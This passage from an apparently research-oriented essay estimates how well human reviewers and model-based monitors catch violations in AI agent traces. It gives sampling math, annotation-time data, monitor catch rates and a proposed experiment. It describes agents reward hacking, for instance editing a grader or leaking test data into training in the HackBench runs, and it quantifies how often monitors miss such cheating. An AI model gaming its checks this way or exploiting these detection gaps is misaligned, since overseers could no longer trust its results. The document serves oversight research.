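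Planted cases can also measure how much reviewers catch. Many airports project recorded images of threats into X-rays of real bags to measure how many threats screeners detect, as Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues describe. An institute could do the same with transcripts. If a reviewer found 12 of 20 planted violations, the estimated catch rate would be 60 percent, with a 95 percent range of roughly 39 to 78 percent. The estimate would apply only to violations that resemble the planted ones. The planted transcripts would also have to pass as ordinary ones, or reviewers might recognize them as tests.

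### Breaks, rotation and second readers

Breaks and rotation, in which reviewers take turns or switch tasks, address tiredness but don't make violations any more common. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotation and training in recognizing signs of fatigue, but they base this on research about automation in general, not on a trial with people who review agents. Existing time limits offer little guidance. In 2015, US airport screeners could spend at most 30 minutes at a time on X-ray images, and it was unclear where that limit had come from.

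In Turan's simulation, five reviewers with a capacity of 25 actions each could review the 125 actions in rotation and miss nothing, because the simulation assumes that fresh reviewers are perfect. The result is therefore little help in deciding how often real reviewers should rotate.

The evidence on second readers is mixed. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which having two people search reduced the prevalence effect and another in which it didn't. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists searching in pairs among the remedies that failed to improve detection of rare targets. Two readers often miss the same target, so the second adds less than expected.

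Becker and colleagues describe experiments that delayed people's answers or showed them which parts of an image they hadn't looked at. Neither change eliminated the prevalence effect.

The prevalence effect disappeared when researchers asked people to pick the item that most resembled the target, instead of asking whether a target was present. But people then had to pick something from every image, including the many with no target. When other researchers added a second step, in which people decided whether the item they had picked was a target, the effect returned. A trace reviewer could similarly mark the most questionable step in every trace, but somebody would still have to decide which marked steps were unwanted, and most of them would be harmless.

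## How the catch changes with the number and length of traces

Few teams can have people read every trace. An owner with 5,000 recorded runs of the warehouse robot might have time to review 100, or more if the reviewer reads each one faster. We can use probability to estimate what each choice would catch, but the estimate depends on assumptions about the reviewer. Numbers in the worked examples are invented unless attributed to a named study.

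### One catch or most of the violations

Write $p$ for the prevalence, $d$ for the catch rate and $n$ for the number of traces read. A randomly chosen trace contains a violation with probability $p$, and the reviewer then recognizes it with probability $d$. Each trace therefore produces a catch with probability $pd$ and no catch with probability $1-pd$. If the traces are independent, all $n$ of them produce no catch with probability $(1-pd)^n$, which gives

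$$P(\text{at least one catch}) = 1-(1-pd)^n$$

If 2 percent of the runs contain a violation and the reviewer catches 40 percent of the violations they read, the chance of a catch on any one trace is $pd = 0.02 \times 0.4 = 0.008$. The chance of no catches in 100 traces is $0.992^{100}$, or about 0.45, so the chance of at least one is about 55 percent.

The 5,000 runs contain 100 violations in all, though, and the reviewer catches an average of 0.8 of them.

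| Traces read, out of 5,000 | Chance of at least one catch | Average share of all violations caught |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 33% | 0.4% |
| 100 | 55% | 0.8% |
| 200 | 80% | 1.6% |
| 373 | 95% | 3% |
| 5,000 | Almost 100% | 40% |

The middle column matters most for repairing the specification, and the last column for removing bad runs from a training set. Even if reviewers read every run once, 60 percent of the violations would remain in the set.

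A reviewer who reads 100 traces will catch nothing 45 percent of the time, so a report of no problems from that many traces is weak evidence that there are none. If the prevalence were 0.2 percent instead of 2 percent, a reviewer would need to read about 3,700 traces instead of 373 to have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one problem.

### Near-copies and the effective number of traces

The formula applies to independent traces, but search programs often return near-copies. In one case, about 200 driving failures fell into about 12 groups. Suppose the reviewer's 100 traces consist of 20 groups of five near-copies, and that a violation appears either in all five traces of a group or in none.

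If the reviewer judges each copy afresh, they have five chances to notice a violation and will do so with probability $1 - 0.6^5$, or 92 percent. But only 20 groups could contain one, so the chance of at least one catch is

$$1-(1-0.02 \times 0.92)^{20} \approx 0.31$$

If the reviewer instead judges every copy the same way as the first, the other four don't raise the chance, which is $1-0.992^{20}$, or 15 percent. The *effective sample size* is the number of unrelated traces that would give the same chance.

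| The 100 traces | Chance of at least one catch | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| All unrelated | 55% | 100 |
| 20 groups of five, each copy judged afresh | 31% | 46 |
| 20 groups of five, every copy judged like the first | 15% | 20 |

The average number of catches is 0.8 in every row. When traces are copies of each other, catches tend to occur together, so the reviewer more often finds nothing and occasionally finds the same problem several times. Reading one trace from each of 100 groups would bring the chance of at least one catch back to 55 percent, if there are that many groups and the grouping program hasn't put different problems in the same group.

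### Why the average catch rate misleads

Adding reviewers may raise a low catch rate less than expected, because some violations are much harder to see than others. In the silent-defect study, success ranged from 8 percent on one programming task to 75 percent on another. If half of all kinds of violation had the lower rate and half had the higher one, the average would be 41.5 percent.

If every kind had the average rate, three independent reviewers would catch $1 - 0.585^3$, or 80 percent. With the two actual rates, they catch $1-0.92^3$, or 22 percent, of the hard kinds and $1-0.25^3$, or 98 percent, of the easy ones, for an average of 60 percent.

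| Reviewers | Hard kinds caught | Easy kinds caught | True average | What the average rate suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 75% | 41.5% | 41.5% |
| 2 | 15% | 94% | 55% | 66% |
| 3 | 22% | 98% | 60% | 80% |
| 10 | 57% | Almost 100% | 78% | 99.5% |

After the second reviewer, nearly all of the gain comes from the hard kinds, and it comes slowly. Catching 95 percent of them would take 36 reviewers. That estimate is optimistic because it assumes that reviewers miss things independently.

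The same difficulty arises when reviewers read more traces. If 1 percent of traces contain an easy violation and another 1 percent contain a hard one, a reviewer who reads 100 traces has a 53 percent chance of catching at least one easy violation and an 8 percent chance of catching at least one hard one. To have a 53 percent chance of catching a hard one, the reviewer would need to read about 940 traces. A team that stops after its first few catches will probably have found only easy violations.

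### A filter before the reviewer

When a program selects the traces that a person reads, the overall catch rate is $f \times d$, where $f$ is the share of violations the program flags and $d$ is the share of those that the reviewer recognizes.

METR's best monitors caught 87 percent of reward hacking at a 5 percent false-positive rate, and participants in the last web-agent study recognized 54 percent of wrong answers. These rates come from different tasks, so combining them is only an illustration. Among 5,000 traces with 100 violations, a monitor with METR's rates would flag 87 violations and 245 acceptable traces. A reviewer who read all 332 and recognized 54 percent of the violations would catch about 47 of the 100. The same reviewer would catch three or four by reading 332 traces chosen at random.

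The filter therefore makes the reviewer's time about 13 times as productive, but even a perfect reviewer of the flagged traces couldn't catch more than 87 percent.

The calculation requires the reviewer's catch rate on *flagged* violations, which may differ from the rate on all violations. The table compares two filters that each flag 62.5 percent of violations, half of which are easy for the reviewer and half hard.

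| | Easy violations | Hard violations | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer alone | 75% | 8% | 41.5% |
| Filter A alone | 95% | 30% | 62.5% |
| Filter A, then reviewer | 71% | 2% | 37% |
| Filter B alone | 30% | 95% | 62.5% |
| Filter B, then reviewer | 23% | 8% | 15% |

Multiplying the two averages would predict 26 percent for both filters. Filter A does better because the violations it finds are ones the reviewer can also recognize. Filter B finds nearly all of the hard violations, but the reviewer dismisses most of them as false alarms. Filter B would be more valuable than Filter A if its output also showed the reviewer where to look and why.

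Some research teams already give annotators this kind of help. *SearchAuditor* (2026) studies failed runs of search agents, which averaged 73 messages and about 65,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed regions that might contain an error and gave a reason for each. One annotator checked every proposal against the trace and could move, relabel or discard it. *Failure as a Process* (2026) covers 1,794 runs of coding agents with more than 63,000 steps, too many to annotate by hand alone. The same model drafted the labels, but two people reviewed each complete failed run before finalizing them. Reviewing whole runs takes longer but gives people a chance to find errors the model missed.

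### Many quick readings or a few thorough ones

A reviewer with a fixed number of hours can read many traces quickly or a few carefully. Write $H$ for the total minutes available, $t$ for the minutes spent on each trace and $d(t)$ for the catch rate at that pace. The reviewer reads $H/t$ traces, so the average number of catches is

$$p \cdot \frac{H}{t} \cdot d(t)$$

Since $p$ and $H$ are the same for every plan, the best plan has the highest $d(t)/t$, the catch rate per minute of reading. The table applies two invented assumptions to ten hours of review at a prevalence of 2 percent.

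| Minutes per trace | Traces read | Catch rate if the first minutes help most | Average catches | Catch rate if understanding comes slowly | Average catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 200 | 20% | 0.80 | 5% | 0.20 |
| 6 | 100 | 35% | 0.70 | 25% | 0.50 |
| 12 | 50 | 50% | 0.50 | 60% | 0.60 |
| 30 | 20 | 60% | 0.24 | 75% | 0.30 |

Three minutes per trace is the best choice under the first assumption but the worst under the second, where the reviewer moves on before understanding what the agent was supposed to do. The best time per trace depends on how the catch rate grows with reading time, which no study of trace reviewers has measured with randomly assigned time limits.

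In 2017 work by OpenAI and DeepMind on training simulated robots from human judgments, people shown very short clips needed a while just to understand the situation. With longer clips, their time grew roughly in proportion to the length. This finding concerns time, not accuracy, but it suggests that reviewers need some time to get oriented in each recording. They probably need more for a coding agent's trace, because they have to learn the task. Giving a reviewer several traces of the same task in a row could spread that time across them.

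The best pace may also differ between kinds of violation. A reviewer might notice a blocked fire exit in seconds but need half an hour to find a wrong assumption in a calculation. Quick reading would then never catch the wrong assumption, however many traces the reviewer read. A team could skim most traces and read a random few in depth.

Reading a trace a second time takes time that reviewers could spend on a new one. If 2 percent of traces contain a violation and each reading has a 40 percent chance of catching it, reading 100 traces once catches an average of 0.8 violations. Reading 50 traces twice, with independent readings, catches an average of $50 \times 0.02 \times (1-0.6^2)$, or 0.64. Reading new traces is the better use of time as long as there are enough of them, although a second reading can reveal some of what the first one missed.

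### How long people spend on a trace

The best records of reading time come from data sets built by having people locate errors in failed runs. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs by teams of language-model agents. Three experts identified the agent responsible for each failure and the earliest step that would have led to success if corrected. They sometimes had to visit the same websites as the agent to find out whether information was missing or the agent had overlooked it. The work took them 84 hours in total.

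*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) had four annotators mark every error in 148 traces from general research questions and software repairs. In *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 22 computer science students looked for the step that caused the failure in much longer traces. *Beyond Final Answers* (2026) had people check agents' work in industrial tasks for made-up information.

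| Data set | Average length | Time per trace | Help from a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | 22 steps | About 27 minutes | None reported |
| TRAIL, research questions | 8 spans | 30 minutes | None reported |
| TRAIL, software repairs | 33 spans | 40 minutes | None reported |
| LongRCA Bench | 156 steps | 30 to 40 minutes | Summaries of what happened, without judgments |
| Industrial tasks | Not reported | 8 to 12 minutes | A verdict and a suggested location |

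A span is one recorded operation, such as a call to a model or a tool. The TRAIL times cover only the first annotation. Four rounds of checking brought the totals to about 110 and 120 minutes.

People spent far less time on each step when traces were long. TRAIL's software traces had about four times as many spans as its other traces but took only a third longer to annotate. In LongRCA Bench, annotators had 12 to 15 seconds per step, compared with more than a minute in Who&When. The data sets divide runs into steps differently, so smaller steps may explain part of this gap. Long traces may also contain more repetition. But annotators who spend half an hour on 156 steps have to skim some of them, and a reviewer who skims can miss a violation that takes up one step.

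Reading everything would take much longer. The average search trace has 65,000 tokens, or roughly 49,000 words, and would take more than three hours to read at 240 words a minute. The much shorter time in the industrial tasks may mean that a suggested location saves time, or only that those traces were shorter or easier to judge.

### Agreement about failures and about steps

People agree fairly well on whether a run failed. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), graduate students in AI used a list of requirements to judge whether agents had completed computer tasks. Two people judging the same runs independently agreed on 89 to 99 percent of them, depending on the agent. Their kappa scores, which correct for chance agreement, were 0.77 to 0.88, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.

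Reviewers agree much less on where a run went wrong. In LongRCA Bench, two annotators chose the same step in 40 percent of comparisons. Their choices were within five steps of each other in 50 percent and more than 20 steps apart in 38 percent. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three people looked for errors at every step of 50 failed runs, and their kappa was 0.54.

One run in LongRCA Bench shows why the step containing an error can be hard to find. An agent planned a three-day trip on a budget of \$1,200. At step 74 of 223, it recorded \$317, the price of one night's lodging, as the total for two nights. The agent later checked the plan and corrected an unrelated mistake in the budget for food and activities, but it left the lodging total at \$317 instead of \$634. A reviewer who skimmed the second half would see the agent carefully checking its work and could miss the error.

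Much of the disagreement was about which agent was responsible. The median gap between two annotators' chosen steps was zero when they blamed the same member of the agent team and 42 when they blamed different members. Two people can understand a failure equally well and still disagree about whether to blame the agent that gave a bad instruction or the one that followed it.

People also find it harder to say how an agent failed than what harm resulted. In *ATBench* (2026), three graduate students classified 50 unsafe traces. Their labels matched the final ones for real-world harm in 80 to 88 percent of traces, but for type of failure in only 60 to 72 percent.

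The TRAIL figures look better, since reviewers changed only 5 to 6 percent of spans. Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues take this as a sign of high agreement. But the reviewers were checking labels somebody else had written, and people may accept a plausible label they wouldn't have chosen. Most spans also contained no error, so there was little to change.

The agreement on whole runs matters more to an owner who only wants to know which runs are unwanted. But those annotators had a list of requirements, whereas a reviewer looking for intent violations has to notice things that aren't on any list. All the runs in Who&When and LongRCA Bench had failed, so neither data set can show how often people overlook failures, or whether they overlook more in long traces.

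### LLM judges on long traces

Researchers have measured the effect of length on LLM judges more directly. Zhang, Yin and colleagues divided some of the runs in Who&When into five groups by length, from 5–17 steps to 93–130 steps, and asked GPT-4o to find the decisive step. Its accuracy fell as the runs got longer and was close to zero in the longest group. Its accuracy at naming the responsible agent fell less. Some decline in step accuracy is inevitable, because a random guess is right 10 percent of the time in a 10-step run and 1 percent in a 100-step run.

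The models in TRAIL also did worse on longer inputs, with correlations between length and accuracy of about −0.3 to −0.4. These models were from early 2025, and several couldn't fit the software traces into their input. Newer systems still have difficulty. The best method in LongRCA Bench, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash, found the exact step in 24 percent of runs. All six methods did best on the shortest runs, but accuracy didn't fall steadily after that, and the best method's accuracy rose from 19 percent in the second-longest group to 24 percent in the longest. Zhang, Feng and colleagues warn against treating length as the cause, because the groups also contained different mixtures of tasks.

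HackBench, from *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), tests whether models can locate cheating in full research runs. In each run, an agent tries to raise its score on a machine-learning problem, such as training a language model within a fixed computing budget. The benchmark contains 169 runs from 13 tasks. The median run has 264 commands and more than a million characters, and the median number of cheating commands is one.

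Only 41 of the runs contain cheating that arose naturally. GPT-5.6 Sol screened each transcript in eight pieces, and people audited what it found. This group excludes any cheating the screening missed, so the natural cases may be easier than average for a model to find.

For the other 128, a model inserted the cheating into a real run. For example, it added the held-out test data to the training data, or edited the grader to count only the best result. It then changed later outputs to match what the inserted commands would have done. Two other models checked the result, and people decided the cases where those two disagreed.

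Eight models read the runs and flagged commands as cheating. The table gives results for four of the models. Recall and precision are measured on individual commands, and F1 combines the two. Li and colleagues calculated each score per run and then averaged across runs.

| Model | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 73% | 70% | 65% |
| Muse Wonder | 65% | 68% | 61% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69% | 55% | 53% |
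| GLM-5.2 | 33% | 37% | 32% |

Even the best model missed more than a quarter of the cheating commands in an average run. Every run contained cheating, so the results don't show how often the models would flag an honest run. A team would need to know that before using a model as a filter. Li and colleagues don't compare the models with people or break down the results by length.

The size of these runs does indicate what a human reviewer would be up against. At 240 words a minute, reading the median transcript in full would take about 12 hours. Suppose a reviewer samples 50 of the 264 commands at random and recognizes cheating 80 percent of the time when they see it. If there is one cheating command, the chance of a catch is

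$$\frac{50}{264} \times 0.8 \approx 0.15$$

With eight cheating commands, close to the benchmark's average, and an independent chance of catching each one, the reviewer would have about a 73 percent chance of catching at least one. Related commands often appear close together and look alike, so the actual chance would depend on how the reviewer picked the sample.

### An experiment on number and length

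No published study appears to have varied both the number and the length of traces with human reviewers. Comparing existing data sets can't replace one, because their long traces also come from different tasks. An experiment could keep the violations the same and change only what surrounds them:

1. Researchers take runs of about 30 steps, some with confirmed violations of several kinds, and make long versions by inserting about 270 steps of ordinary work. They update later outputs to match, as in HackBench.
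2. They randomly assign each reviewer 20 or 80 traces, all short or all long, with the same prevalence in every set.
3. They give some reviewers a fixed time per trace and others a fixed total to divide as they like.
4. They record each verdict, the step the reviewer objects to, the time spent and the false alarms, and compare early and late traces to check for fatigue.

Fixing the time per trace would show how much length lowers the catch rate when reviewers can't spend more time on longer traces. Fixing the total time would show whether reviewers given 80 traces catch more violations overall than reviewers given 20, or just read less carefully.

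An experiment comparing short and long traces would need about 95 judgments of violating traces per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 60 to 40 percent. It would need more if each reviewer judged several traces. If 10 percent of traces contained violations, reviewers would have to read 950 traces per group, which would take 475 hours at half an hour each. Raising the prevalence to 50 percent would cut this to 95 hours per group, but reviewers tend to catch more violations when violations are common (the prevalence effect), so the measured catch rates would probably be higher than in ordinary work. The difference between short and long traces might still be similar in ordinary work.
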